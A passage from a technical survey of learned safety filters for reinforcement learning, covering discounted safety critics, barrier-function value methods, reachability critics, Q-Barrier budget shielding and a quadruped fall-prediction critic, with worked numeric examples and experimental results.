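where c is the immediate cost. Define the margin as h = ε − V, which is positive while the predicted cost is below the threshold. This h would be a barrier if the filter could always keep it from going negative.

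1. Before a failure c = 0, so V(s′) = Q(s, a)/γ.
2. The filter accepts any action with Q(s, a) ≤ ε. This ensures only that V(s′) ≤ ε/γ, which is more than ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the next state may score 0.111.
3. The discrete barrier condition, h(next) ≥ (1 − η)·h(now), becomes Q(s, a) ≤ γ·[V(s) + η(ε − V(s))]. In its most lenient form, with η = 1, this is Q(s, a) ≤ γε.
4. The best available action has Q(s, a) = V(s). If V(s) lies between γε and ε, no action meets even the lenient condition.

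Lowering the threshold only moves this band of states. V grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step on the way to an unavoidable failure, so it eventually crosses any positive threshold, whatever the agent does. A step that incurs a cost can lower V, which matters for methods that compare predicted cost with a remaining budget.

With γ = 0.9, a state that is certain to fail in 22 steps scores 0.9²² = 0.0985. This is below a threshold of 0.1, so the filter accepts it. One step later the score is 0.109 and the filter rejects every action, when it is already too late for any of them to prevent the failure. Because the score combines the probability of failure with its delay, an 11% chance of failing at the next step scores almost the same as certain failure 22 steps away.

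Suppose the cart moves at 2 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and acts every 0.02 seconds. To stop in time, it must start braking at least 2 metres from the end of the track. If it coasts for one more step at that point, it will run off the end 87 steps after that decision, even under full braking. Coasting therefore scores 0.9⁸⁷, or about 0.0001, so the filter allows it, although braking at that step would have saved the cart.

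The table gives the settings from several experiments and the number of steps from which a certain failure passes the test.

| Experiment | γ | Threshold | Certain failure passes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL, default | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 steps away |
| Recovery RL, first navigation task | 0.8 | 0.3 | 6 steps away |
| Recovery RL, maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3 steps away |
| Recovery RL, surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 6 steps away |

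Such short horizons can be enough for machines that stop quickly, but heavy or fast machines need longer ones. In the first navigation task, for example, the action sets the velocity directly, so the agent can turn away from an obstacle almost at once.

Raising γ to 0.98 would give the coasting cart a score of 0.17, and the filter would reject the action. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critics for several values of γ, high scores spread across the whole map if γ was too large, which made safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart. A larger γ also increases learning errors, because an error repeated in each update can add up to 1/(1 − γ) times its size, which is 10 times for γ = 0.9 and 50 times for γ = 0.98.

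One way to avoid this problem is to predict failure within a fixed time, without discounting. Other researchers keep the discount and look for conditions under which it is harmless.

### Value functions with a gap

*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy et al., 2023) gives the agent a reward of 1 for every safe step and ends the episode at a failure. The paper considers systems without randomness, where a state from which the agent can stay safe forever has the value 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A state from which the agent can take at most k more safe steps has a value of no more than (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

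Now suppose every doomed state fails within H steps. Then no state can have a value between (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, doomed states have values of at most 9.6, and safe states have a value of exactly 100. Tan and colleagues prove that h = V − R is a control barrier function for any threshold R in this gap. V changes along a doomed path but stays below the gap, so the threshold separates doomed states from safe ones. In the cart example, a threshold of 0.1 failed because a doomed cart could take more than 21 steps to fail.

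The gap also allows for learning errors. A second theorem allows the learned value to be wrong by up to γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)) at any state, which is about 45 in this example. This bound, which Tan and colleagues call very permissive, shrinks quickly as H grows. If failure can become unavoidable 500 steps before it happens, the permitted error is only 0.33 on a scale of 0 to 100. Randomness would also produce values within the gap, since a state with an even chance of survival has a value somewhere in the middle.

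They tested the idea on the cart-pole by measuring how often a learned h satisfied the barrier conditions at sampled states. An ordinary network, trained for two million steps, scored 493 out of a possible 500 when it controlled the cart itself, but its h met the conditions at only 48% of the sampled states. A policy that balances well visits few dangerous states, so a high score is weak evidence that the values are accurate elsewhere.

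Tan and colleagues got better results by limiting the network's output to the possible range of values, training it directly to give failed states a value of zero, and starting episodes from more varied positions. With all three changes, h met the conditions at almost every sampled state, but its safe set was smaller. This version still did not prevent every failure when used to filter random actions.

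In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) scale the penalty for failure to offset discounting, which shrinks a fixed penalty more the later the failure occurs. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per safe step and a fixed penalty of 10, an agent that fails after 22 safe steps collects a discounted reward of 9.0 and a discounted penalty of 0.98, so its starting state has a positive value. Their penalty is 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), where t is the time step at which the agent fails. After 22 steps this is about 102, which discounting reduces to 10, and the starting state's value becomes −1.0. In theory, every doomed state has a negative value and every safe state a positive one, however distant the failure, so the filter can use a threshold of zero.

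The penalty grows exponentially over an episode, reaching about 376,000 after 100 steps with γ = 0.9, so the method has to limit the length of episodes. In a simulation where a car must steer around a central obstacle, a parameter search gave a threshold of 67 rather than zero. The filtered agent earned an average return of 7.1, against 2.8 for Lagrangian relaxation, and neither left the safe region in any test. An unconstrained agent earned 46 but stayed safe in under 2% of episodes.

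Sue and colleagues then used the method on a soft silicone limb that bends when electric current heats wires inside it. The limb had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical, and their simulator was typically wrong by about 15 degrees. With the threshold raised to 90, the filter kept the limb within the limit but made its movements very cautious. They acknowledge that the guarantee no longer applies when the learned values are inexact, which means the threshold has to be tuned by trial and error.

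### Predicting the worst moment

The reachability value from the first section needs no discount, because it keeps only the worst moment ahead. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, learn it for pairs of states and actions from recorded transitions. With signs reversed to match h, their equation is

Q(s, a) = min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) },

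where l(s) is the present distance from failure. Accepting only actions with Q(s, a) ≥ 0 keeps the system safe for a simple reason. If the smaller of the two terms is at least zero, both are. The present state is therefore safe, and at the next state some action again has a score of at least zero.

If the cart coasts one step too long, it will overshoot the end of the track by at least 4 centimetres, whatever it does next. Coasting therefore scores −0.04, and the filter rejects it. The score does not shrink with the 87 steps between the action and the overshoot, but it is close to zero, so a critic that is wrong by 5 centimetres could still let the action pass.

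Removing the discount makes the critic harder to train. Each update in ordinary Q-learning shrinks existing errors by a factor of γ, but the reachability equation has no such factor. It also has more than one solution. For a cart parked 3 metres from the end, the equation becomes V = min{3, V}, which holds for V = 3 but also for V = 1 and V = −5. He et al. prove that every exact solution is safe to use as long as it permits some action somewhere, because the wrong solutions err only by being too cautious. They add a term to the training objective that favours the solution with the largest safe set.

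This proof does not cover approximate solutions, whose errors can in principle grow without limit, so many researchers restore a discount. In He and colleagues' simulation of a vehicle among four round obstacles, training stabilized with or without a discount, and the learned safe sets looked similar.

### Putting the action inside the barrier

The reachability critic is one example of a more general object. An ordinary barrier function scores only states, so its filter needs a prediction of the next one. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, define a barrier that scores the state and the action together. With the sign convention used above, it must meet three conditions:

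- Every state in the safe set satisfies the safety limits.
- At each of these states, at least one action has Q(s, a) ≥ 0.
- Every action with Q(s, a) ≥ 0 leads to another state in the safe set.

If engineers have a valid h, they can set Q(s, a) = h(s′). A network can learn Q from recorded transitions, so the filter needs no equations of motion at runtime.

The journal version, *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (2026), assumes that the equations are known and uses the idea to save computing time. Finding the nearest safe action can be slow when h is a large neural network. The paper restricts Q to a quadratic function of the action, with coefficients that depend on the state, which makes that action much easier to find. The restriction makes Q less accurate, and the paper works out how much error the filter can tolerate.

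Suppose every safe state has an action that leads to a next state with h of at least λ, and the learned Q is wrong by at most Δ. The filter accepts actions with a learned score of at least λ − Δ.

1. The good action has a true score of at least λ, so its learned score is at least λ − Δ. The filter therefore always has an action to choose.
2. Any accepted action has a true score of at least λ − 2Δ. If Δ is no more than half of λ, this is at least zero, and the next state is safe.

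With λ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.02, the filter requires a learned score of 0.03, and every accepted action has a true score of at least 0.01. In simulations of a pendulum between elastic walls, a learned barrier without the extra margin allowed several violations, while one with λ = 0.05 kept almost all trajectories inside the safe set. Failures can still occur because the program cannot always find the best action and an error bound measured on samples may not hold everywhere.

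The 2025 paper offers a similar guarantee without equations of motion, provided there is an expert controller, such as an emergency braking routine, that is safe from some starting states. If the learned functions violate their conditions by at most e, the designer has to tighten the safety limits by 2e/(1 − β), where β is the fraction of h that must remain after each step (1 − η in the discrete barrier condition). This has the same form as the bound on slack in RL-CBF, where the safe set grew by ε/η.

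For the simulated vehicle, e was 0.083 and β was 0.1, so the formula gives 0.18. He and colleagues tightened the limits by 0.2, so the vehicle had to stay 0.2 away from walls 2.6 from the centre, and its top speed fell from 1 to 0.8. With β = 0.9, the same error would require tightening by 1.66, more than the whole range of speeds. The reachability equation corresponds to β = 1, for which the formula divides by zero. This is one reason the version learned by reinforcement learning has no guarantee, although its safe set in the vehicle test was larger than the one learned from the expert.

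### Learning about failure from failures

A critic can only learn to predict failures from data that contain some. SQRL has the agent fail in a practice environment, and Recovery RL collects examples of failure beforehand. In Recovery RL's camera-based maze task, 3,466 of the 20,000 recorded steps were violations. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out the data collected beforehand, performance on the block task dropped sharply, though 1,000 recorded steps restored most of it. Tan and colleagues expect an agent that starts with no knowledge to need many violations, and He and colleagues call violations inevitable during data collection unless a simulator replaces the machine.

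Safety critics can sometimes be trained without causing new failures. Tan and colleagues trained critics for three simulated walking robots entirely on stored data and used them to filter random actions. Without a filter, the robots rarely lasted more than 30 steps. Data from a random policy produced the best filter for two of the three robots, ahead of expert data, probably because experts rarely enter the dangerous situations that the filter must detect.

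A working filter also changes the data that the critic receives. The agent never tries a safe action that the critic wrongly rejects, so that error can persist, and only an accident corrects the error of accepting a dangerous action. The task policy makes wrongly accepted actions more likely to matter because it favors rewarding actions among those that pass, and a shortcut past an obstacle is often both rewarding and riskier than the critic predicts. Recovery RL guards against this by training two critics and using the higher of their risk estimates. This helps only where the critics disagree, and both may give the same low estimate in a region with no recorded failures.

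## Q-Barrier: comparing predicted cost with the budget left

A safety critic with a fixed threshold applies the same limit at every step of an episode. This works when a failure must never happen, but not when a task allows some harm. A robot that may touch obstacles ten times per run can take a risky shortcut at the start, but not after nine contacts. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues therefore compare the predicted cost of each action with the agent's remaining budget. They call the method Q-Barrier and apply it to agents that keep adapting to new tasks after training.

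### Agents that adapt without retraining

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns by changing its network's weights, whereas in in-context reinforcement learning the weights stay fixed after training. The network receives the current state and a record of the agent's actions in the present task, including those from earlier episodes, and the rewards and costs that followed. This record is called the context, and the agent's behaviour improves as it grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang et al., 2025) traces the idea to 2016 and the name to 2023. According to the leading hypothesis, training on many tasks teaches the network to carry out its own learning algorithm when it processes the context.

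SafeDarkRoom, one of the test environments, is a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles. The agent sees only its own position. In the first episode, it may step on several obstacles before it finds the goal. In the second, the context contains the positions of those obstacles, so the agent can avoid them. The agent has to explore every new task this way, so it makes its mistakes after deployment.

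Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, developed a training method for such agents called SCARED. It requires the expected cost of every episode to stay within a budget d, and it gives the policy the remaining budget as an input. Training maximises

total reward − λ · Σ max(0, cost of episode k − d),

where the sum runs over the episodes of a task. Suppose the budget is 10 and three episodes have expected costs of 5, 12 and 8. Only the second exceeds the budget, so the penalty is 2λ. An ordinary multiplier on the total would compare 25 with a combined budget of 30, and the two cheap episodes would hide the expensive one. Giving each episode its own multiplier would avoid this, but the designer would have to fix the number of episodes in advance, and Moeini and colleagues found such training less stable.

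SCARED adjusts the multiplier λ based on the episode that exceeds the budget most. Moeini and colleagues prove that if the policy and λ converge, the policy is the best one within the budget. The proof assumes a zero duality gap, and they do not prove that training converges. In their tests, a larger budget led to higher returns in all environments, so the agents had learned to use the budget as an input. But SCARED has no separate check to stop the policy from taking an action it has misjudged.

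### Remaining budget minus predicted cost

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) also gives the policy its remaining budget, and applies a large penalty once the agent has used it up. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews related methods, including one that varies the budget during training and another that requires the running cost to stay within the limit at every step. Q-Barrier uses the remaining budget in a separate test of each action.

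Let B be the budget left and Q₁, …, Q₄ the predictions of four cost critics. The margin of an action a is

margin(a) = B − max{ Q₁(a), Q₂(a), Q₃(a), Q₄(a) }.

If 4 units of the budget are left and the critics predict costs-to-go of 2.1, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0, the margin is 4 − 3.0 = 1. As in Recovery RL, the margin uses the highest prediction in case a single critic underestimates the cost. The critics take the context as input, so their predictions can change as the agent discovers hazards, even though their weights stay fixed.

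Incurring a predicted cost leaves the margin unchanged. Suppose the action above incurs 1 unit of its predicted cost immediately and the other 2 later. After the step, the budget is 3 and the predicted cost-to-go is 2, so the margin is still 1. If the predictions are exact and nothing is random, an action with a nonnegative margin therefore always leads to a state where another such action exists. A fixed threshold on a discounted cost lacks this property. Q-Barrier's critics also use a discount factor, but at 0.999 a cost 200 steps away still counts for 82% of its value.

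### Hard and soft filtering

The hard filter masks every action with a negative margin. If all actions are masked, it selects the one with the lowest predicted cost, as SQRL does.

The soft filter multiplies each action's probability by exp(−overspend), where the overspend is the predicted cost minus the remaining budget, or zero if the action fits the budget. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

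Suppose 4 units of the budget are left and the policy chooses among three actions with predicted costs of 3, 5 and 7. Their probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the action with the highest predicted cost is the most likely.

1. The overspends are 0, 1 and 3.
2. The multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.
3. The products are 0.200, 0.110 and 0.025, which add up to 0.335.
4. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07.

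The hard filter would allow only the first action. The soft filter reduces the chance of choosing an action that exceeds the budget from 80% to 40%. The table shows how the result depends on the budget.

| Filter and remaining budget | Cost 3 | Cost 5 | Cost 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Soft, 8 units left | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Soft, 4 units left | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
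| Soft, 2 units left | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Hard, 4 units left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard, 2 units left (fallback) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With 8 units left, all three actions fit the budget and the soft filter changes nothing. With 2 units left, none of them fits, and the filter ranks them by predicted cost alone. A simpler rule that always multiplied by exp(−predicted cost) would give the probabilities in the 2-unit row regardless of the budget left, so it would discourage higher-cost actions even when they fit the budget.

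Like projection, the soft filter keeps its changes small. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, by the same group, proves that exponential reweighting changes a policy as little as possible for a given expected penalty. The paper measures this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty in that paper is the predicted immediate cost, but the argument also works when the penalty is the overspend.

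For continuous actions, the program samples candidates from the policy, as SQRL does. It draws eight and chooses one, weighting each by exp(−overspend). The weights don't include the policy's probabilities because the sampling already reflects them.

The version that Kwon and colleagues tested is more lenient than the margin formula because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment. With 4 units left and a factor of 1.25, the threshold is 5, so the action with a predicted cost of 5 would pass even the hard filter. The program also rescales costs, which affects how strictly the soft filter treats an overspend. If the costs in the example were ten times as large in the program's units, the overspends would be 0, 10 and 30, and the soft filter would act almost exactly like the hard one.

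### How errors use up the margin

Critics make errors in practice, and Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on how much margin these errors can remove in one step. The theorem uses a learned model that predicts the next latent state, which is the network's internal summary of the situation. Let z be the current latent state, z′ the actual next one and ẑ the predicted next one. Q(z, a) is the highest critic prediction for action a at z, and V(z′) is the lowest value of Q among the actions considered at z′.

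1. The action costs c, which leaves a budget of B − c. The best margin at the next step is therefore B − c − V(z′).
2. Adding and subtracting Q(z, a) and V(ẑ) splits this into three parts: [B − Q(z, a)] + [Q(z, a) − c − V(ẑ)] + [V(ẑ) − V(z′)].
3. The first part is the margin of the chosen action.
4. The second part is negative if the critic's prediction was too low. Its Bellman error is Δ = max(0, c + V(ẑ) − Q(z, a)), so this part is at least −Δ.
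5. The third part comes from the latent prediction. If ẑ is within a distance ε of z′, and the critic's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, this part is at least −Lε.

Together, these steps give

next margin ≥ current margin − Δ − Lε.

For example, suppose 4 units of budget are left and the predicted cost is 3, so the margin is 1. The action costs 1, which leaves 3 units. The lowest predicted cost of any next action is 2.30 at the predicted state and 2.35 at the actual one. The Bellman error is therefore 1 + 2.30 − 3 = 0.30, and the latent error is 2.35 − 2.30 = 0.05. The new margin is 3 − 2.35 = 0.65, which equals the old margin minus both errors, 1 − 0.30 − 0.05.

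Small errors can add up. Suppose the agent starts with a margin of zero and always takes the lowest-cost action, but errors reduce the margin by 0.05 per step. After 100 steps, the best margin is −5, so the agent may exceed its budget by 5 units. The locomotion tasks in the experiments last 200 steps and have budgets of at most 5, so the same error could put the agent 10 units over budget. This is the worst case, since errors in the other direction would restore some of the margin.

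The soft filter adds another source of loss because it sometimes chooses an action that is more expensive than necessary. In the three-action example, the second and third actions cost 2 and 4 units more than the first, so the average excess is 0.33 × 2 + 0.07 × 4, or about 0.96 units in a single step. Kwon and colleagues call this difference the selection gap. Their bound for a whole episode that starts with a nonnegative margin is

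total cost − budget ≤ sum over all steps of (selection gap + Δ + Lε).

Chance also contributes to Δ, even if the critic predicts the average cost perfectly. If an action costs 2 units half the time and nothing otherwise, its expected cost is 1, so the error used in the theorem is 1 whenever the cost occurs.

Kwon and colleagues therefore do not claim a closed-loop guarantee, which would cover the agent and the filter running together for a whole episode. The theorem describes what follows from a given action, but the soft filter can choose actions with a negative margin, and training does not limit the size of the prediction errors. When they checked the critics, the predictions were high enough at about 90% of steps in three of the five environments, but at only 70% and 72% in the other two. The check used discounted, rescaled costs, so its error values cannot be inserted into the theorem.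 Using the highest of the four predictions instead of their average raised the share of steps with high enough predictions from 79% to 90% in one environment but lowered it from 93% to 90% in another.

### Results against SCARED

Kwon and colleagues used five environments:

- In SafeDarkRoom, the agent searches a grid for the goal. Each step onto an obstacle costs 1.
- In SafetyPoint and SafetyCar, simulated robots search for a goal without sensors that would reveal it or the obstacles.
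- In SafetyAnt and SafetyHalfCheetah, walking robots incur costs related to a hidden target speed.

In the first three, most goals and obstacles were near the centre in training tasks and near the edges in test tasks, so the agents were tested on layouts that were rare in training. The walking robots had an easier test, with new target speeds from the same range as in training. Each method ran on 100 test tasks with various budgets, for 10 to 50 episodes per task. Q-Barrier used the soft filter.

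In SafeDarkRoom, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Average return rose from 0.62 with SCARED to 0.90 with Q-Barrier, while average cost per episode fell from 1.66 to 0.87. In SafetyAnt, return rose from 248 to 324 and cost fell by 74%, from 1.34 to 0.34. In SafetyHalfCheetah, cost fell by 81%, from 1.84 to 0.35, but return also fell by 39%, from 253 to 154. The next table shows the changes relative to SCARED in a separate comparison, averaged over a range of budgets.

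| Environment | Return | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54% | −44% |
| SafetyPoint | +36% | −2% |
| SafetyCar | +10% | −1% |
| SafetyAnt | +31% | −74% |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | −39% | −81% |

For Point and Car, Q-Barrier's costs were higher than SCARED's at first. They fell below SCARED's in the third episode for Point and the second for Car, and from then on they were 25% and 20% lower on average. The overall cost changes were small, apparently because the high early costs cancelled most of this reduction. The critics have little context in the first episodes and probably can't locate the obstacles, so the filter offers the least protection then.

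Q-Barrier kept average cost within the budget except when the budget was close to zero, where a single small cost is enough to exceed it. With a budget of about 1 in SafeDarkRoom, it stayed within the budget and collected a total return of more than 40 over 50 episodes. SCARED was too cautious to use its budget and collected less than 10.

These results are averages, which can hide high-cost episodes, as in Safety Gym. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* makes this criticism of earlier work, including the Q-Barrier paper. It tests another reweighting method, which penalises predicted immediate cost and adjusts the multiplier between episodes after deployment. In HalfCheetah, this method had a slightly lower average cost than the baseline but went over budget in 16% of episodes, compared with 12% for the baseline. In Ant, it went over budget about half as often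 as the baseline, but by twice as much each time. The comparison did not include Q-Barrier, so it is unclear how often Q-Barrier's episodes go over budget.

### How much the filter contributes

Q-Barrier adds a filter to an agent whose training already includes a Lagrange multiplier. The experiments never apply the filter to an agent trained for reward alone, so they do not test whether it could replace training with a multiplier. The comparison with SCARED does not isolate the filter's effect either. Both networks train for the same number of rounds, but Q-Barrier's also learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and the cost, which can improve the policy even if the filter never intervenes.

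Kwon and colleagues separated the two effects in SafeDarkRoom.

| Version | Return | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 0.63 | 1.66 |
| Extra prediction objectives, no filter | 0.81 | 2.00 |
| Filter, no extra prediction objectives | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Either addition alone raised return but slightly raised cost. Only the combination reduced cost, probably because the filter needs accurate critics, which the prediction objectives help to provide. The number of critics also mattered. With one critic instead of four, return was 0.77 and cost was 1.24.

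The paper has no such breakdown for the other environments, but other measurements suggest that the filter rarely intervened in three of them. While some budget remained, a single action sampled from the policy passed the check at 99.9% of steps in Point, 99.5% in Car and 97% in Ant. The budgets for Point and Car ranged from 10 to 50, whereas SCARED's average costs after the first episodes were 4.0 and 3.0. A filter that compares predicted cost with the remaining budget rarely needs to intervene when the limits are this generous. Much of the improvement in these environments may therefore come from the extra training objectives, although a few interventions at critical moments could also matter.

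HalfCheetah is the exception. At about a fifth of its steps, none of the sampled actions passed, and sampling 16 instead of 8 made almost no difference. The robot carried out an action with a negative margin at 26% of all steps, compared with less than 5% in the other environments. Kwon and colleagues note that the latent model was least accurate in HalfCheetah, with an average error about five times that of the next worst environment. If the critics overestimate costs as a result, the filter discourages acceptable actions, which would explain the large loss of return.

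They also compared the filter with the simpler rule that always penalises predicted cost, training both in SafeDarkRoom without the extra prediction objectives. The budget-based filter achieved a return of 0.77 at a cost of 1.75, against 0.63 and 1.83 for the simpler rule. When they changed the penalty strength after training, neither rule was best at every setting. At five times the original strength, for example, the simpler rule had a higher return (0.43 against 0.38) but also a higher cost (1.38 against 1.06).

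### Hard against soft, and longer runs

The hard and soft filters performed similarly in most environments. In SafeDarkRoom, the hard filter had slightly lower cost and return than the soft filter. In HalfCheetah, both were higher with the hard filter, even though it is the stricter rule. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned margin. If an action's true margin is close to zero, a small error can move it across the threshold, and the hard filter then either excludes the action or allows it without any penalty. The same error changes the soft filter's probabilities only slightly. Kwon and colleagues used the soft filter in the main experiments because the hard one reduced cost only slightly and inconsistently.

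Both filters depend on how well the network uses its context, and this can get worse over time. The Point and Car agents trained with contexts of about 20 episodes, but Kwon and colleagues ran them for 100, supplying only the most recent 1,500 steps, as in training. In Point, return fell from 0.64 in episode 20 to 0.34 in episode 100, while cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5. In Car, return fell from 0.91 to 0.04 by episode 50. Its cost also fell at first, to 0.2, since an agent that no longer reaches its goal can still stay within its budget.

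## A quadruped robot: predicting a fall half a second ahead

A four-legged robot that catches a foot on a stone may stay upright for another half second before it falls. Once it is falling, it is often too late to save, so a filter has to recognise the danger while the robot still looks stable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to predict whether the robot will stay up for the next H time steps, where H is a fixed horizon. They use the critic to correct the actions of a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog.

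### Why a one-step check can come too late

The discrete barrier condition keeps a robot safe if the barrier function h is valid. But nobody has a formula for a valid h on a legged robot. A score based only on posture leaves out momentum, just as the simple headway rule left out the braking distance.

Suppose h is 40 degrees minus the tilt of the robot's body, and η = 0.2, so h may drop by at most a fifth of its value at each step. A push leaves the robot tilted by 10 degrees and tipping by 4 more at every step. The tilt goes from 10 to 14, 18 and 22 degrees, and h from 30 to 26, 22 and 18. These drops are all small enough to pass the check, which first fails on the next step, to 26 degrees. If the legs can reduce the tipping by at most a third of a degree per step at each step, the robot tips another 22 degrees before it stops. It would have recovered if the legs had started slowing it at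 10 degrees, but if they start at 22, the tilt reaches 44 degrees and the robot falls.

The discounted safety critics described earlier cover failures further ahead, but they give a distant failure a low score even if it is certain. With a fixed horizon, a fall that is certain to happen 25 steps away counts as unsafe, just like a fall at the next step.

### Labels, losses and two buffers

After each run, the training program labels each recorded state 1 if no episode-ending event, such as a fall, occurs within the next H steps, and 0 otherwise. With H = 25 and 50 steps per second, states from roughly the last half second before a fall get the label 0. The critic learns to predict the probability that a state's label is 1.

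An unsafe state n steps before the fall has weight 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.77 at five steps and 0.28 at 25, because Ju and colleagues consider the label less reliable when the fall is further away. Unlike the discount in SQRL, this weight changes how much an example affects training and leaves its target at 0.

The labels switch from 1 to 0 in a single step, which would give the filter little warning. A second loss therefore asks the scores along each recorded run to follow the discrete barrier condition. With Ju and colleagues' settings, a safety threshold of 0.5 and η = 0.5, this is

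h(next) − 0.5 ≥ 0.5 · (h(now) − 0.5).

After a score of 0.9, the next score should be at least 0.7, and a score of 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.1. The critic can avoid such penalties by lowering its score gradually as a fall approaches. For states labelled unsafe, the formula allows the score to rise at most halfway to the threshold, for example from 0.3 to 0.4, although the paper's text describes a stricter rule under which the score must decrease. A third loss penalises steep changes in the score, so that a small change in the robot's state does not switch its classification between safe and unsafe.

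These losses encourage h to behave like a barrier function on recorded data, but they do not make it a valid one. A state 26 steps before an unavoidable fall is labelled 1, and the next state is labelled 0. The labels also depend on the policy in control at the time, so a state from which the robot fell under a poor early policy keeps its 0 even if a better policy could recover.

As the policy improves, falls become rare and the critic has fewer of them to learn from. Yang, Teh and colleagues call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (2026). They prove that the bound on the error of a learned safety estimate grows as the share of violations in the data shrinks. Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw 80% of every training batch from the unsafe buffer.

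This mixture makes the critic more pessimistic. If only 2% of the states the robot visits come shortly before a fall, raising their share to 80% multiplies the odds of the unsafe label by 196. A state with a true risk of 1% then has a risk of about 66% in the training data. The weights and the other losses change this figure, but a score of 0.5 probably corresponds to a real risk well below 50%.

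### Averaging the most pessimistic critics

Ju and colleagues train five critics from different random starting weights and combine their predictions using the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Return Capping* (2025) defines CVaR as the expected value within the worst share α of outcomes. Here the outcomes are the five predictions and α = 0.4, so the combined score is the average of the two lowest predictions.

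If the critics predict 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, the average is 0.71 and the CVaR is 0.50. Recovery RL and Q-Barrier use only the lowest prediction, here 0.40, which makes them more sensitive than CVaR to one bad network. The standard deviation σ, about 0.19 in this example, measures how much the critics' predictions vary.

### From the critic to one linear constraint

The main version of the critic takes both the state and the action as input, so the filter needs no equations of motion. But the score is a complicated function of the action, and finding the nearest action that passes could take a long search, so Ju and colleagues replace the function with a straight-line approximation around the nominal action u₀.

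1. The barrier condition sets a minimum score r, which depends on the score at the previous step.
2. Let g be the gradient, which gives the change in the score per unit change in each component of the action. Near u₀, the score of another action u is approximately h(s, u₀) + g·(u − u₀).
3. The shortfall of the nominal action is e = r − h(s, u₀). If it is positive, the correction must satisfy g·(u − u₀) ≥ e.

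This is a single linear constraint, so the projection formula from the cruise controller applies, and the correction is e·g/|g|². The formula assumes an accurate gradient and leaves out motor limits. Large corrections are less reliable because the approximation gets worse further from u₀. This is one reason Ju and colleagues also train the policy to propose actions close to the filtered ones.

They then add a slack ξ, scaled by the disagreement σ. The filter minimises

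|u − u₀|² + pξ² subject to g·(u − u₀) + σξ ≥ e,

where p is the penalty on slack. To solve this, treat √p·ξ as one more component of the correction. The gradient then has an extra component σ/√p, and its squared length becomes |g|² + σ²/p. The projection formula gives

u* = u₀ + max(0, e) · g / (|g|² + σ²/p).

Greater disagreement increases the denominator, which makes the correction smaller. Suppose a robot has two motors and its previous score was 0.8. The new score must then be at least 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The nominal action (0.50, −0.20) scores 0.55, which leaves a shortfall of 0.10. The gradient is (0.3, 0.4), so |g|² = 0.25. The table uses p = 1 to make the effect visible.

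| Disagreement σ | Correction | Filtered action | Approximate new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.120, 0.160) | (0.620, −0.040) | 0.650 |
| 0.2 | (0.103, 0.138) | (0.603, −0.062) | 0.636 |
| 0.5 | (0.060, 0.080) | (0.560, −0.120) | 0.600 |

Without disagreement, the filter makes up the whole shortfall. At σ = 0.5 it makes up only half.

Ju and colleagues set p to 1,000, which makes the slack matter much less. In this example, σ = 0.5 would shrink the correction by only 0.1%. The slack has a large effect only where the score hardly depends on the action. If the gradient were (0.003, 0.004), the formula without slack would give a correction of length 20. With σ = 0.5 and p = 1,000, the length would be 1.8, and the correction would make up less than a tenth of the shortfall.

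Such flat regions are a known problem with critics trained on yes-or-no labels. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found that safety values based on a classifier barely distinguish between actions until failure is very close. Like Ju and colleagues, they penalise steep gradients in training, which spreads the change in safety value over a wider region. On a robot arm that had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents, their complete method had a safe success rate of 80%, compared with 38% for a filter that switches to a separate safety policy.

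### Weaker corrections where the critics disagree

The slack weakens the correction where the critics' estimates are least certain, even though unfamiliar situations are often the dangerous ones. Ju and colleagues want the filter to relax the constraint only as far as this uncertainty justifies. When the critics' scores differ, their estimates of which action would improve the score may differ too, and a strong push in the wrong direction could itself topple the robot.

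Disagreement among the critics' predictions also lowers the CVaR, which makes the filter intervene sooner. In the example with five predictions, the average of 0.71 would meet a required score of 0.65, but the CVaR of 0.50 does not, so the filter intervenes. The same disagreement makes its correction slightly smaller.

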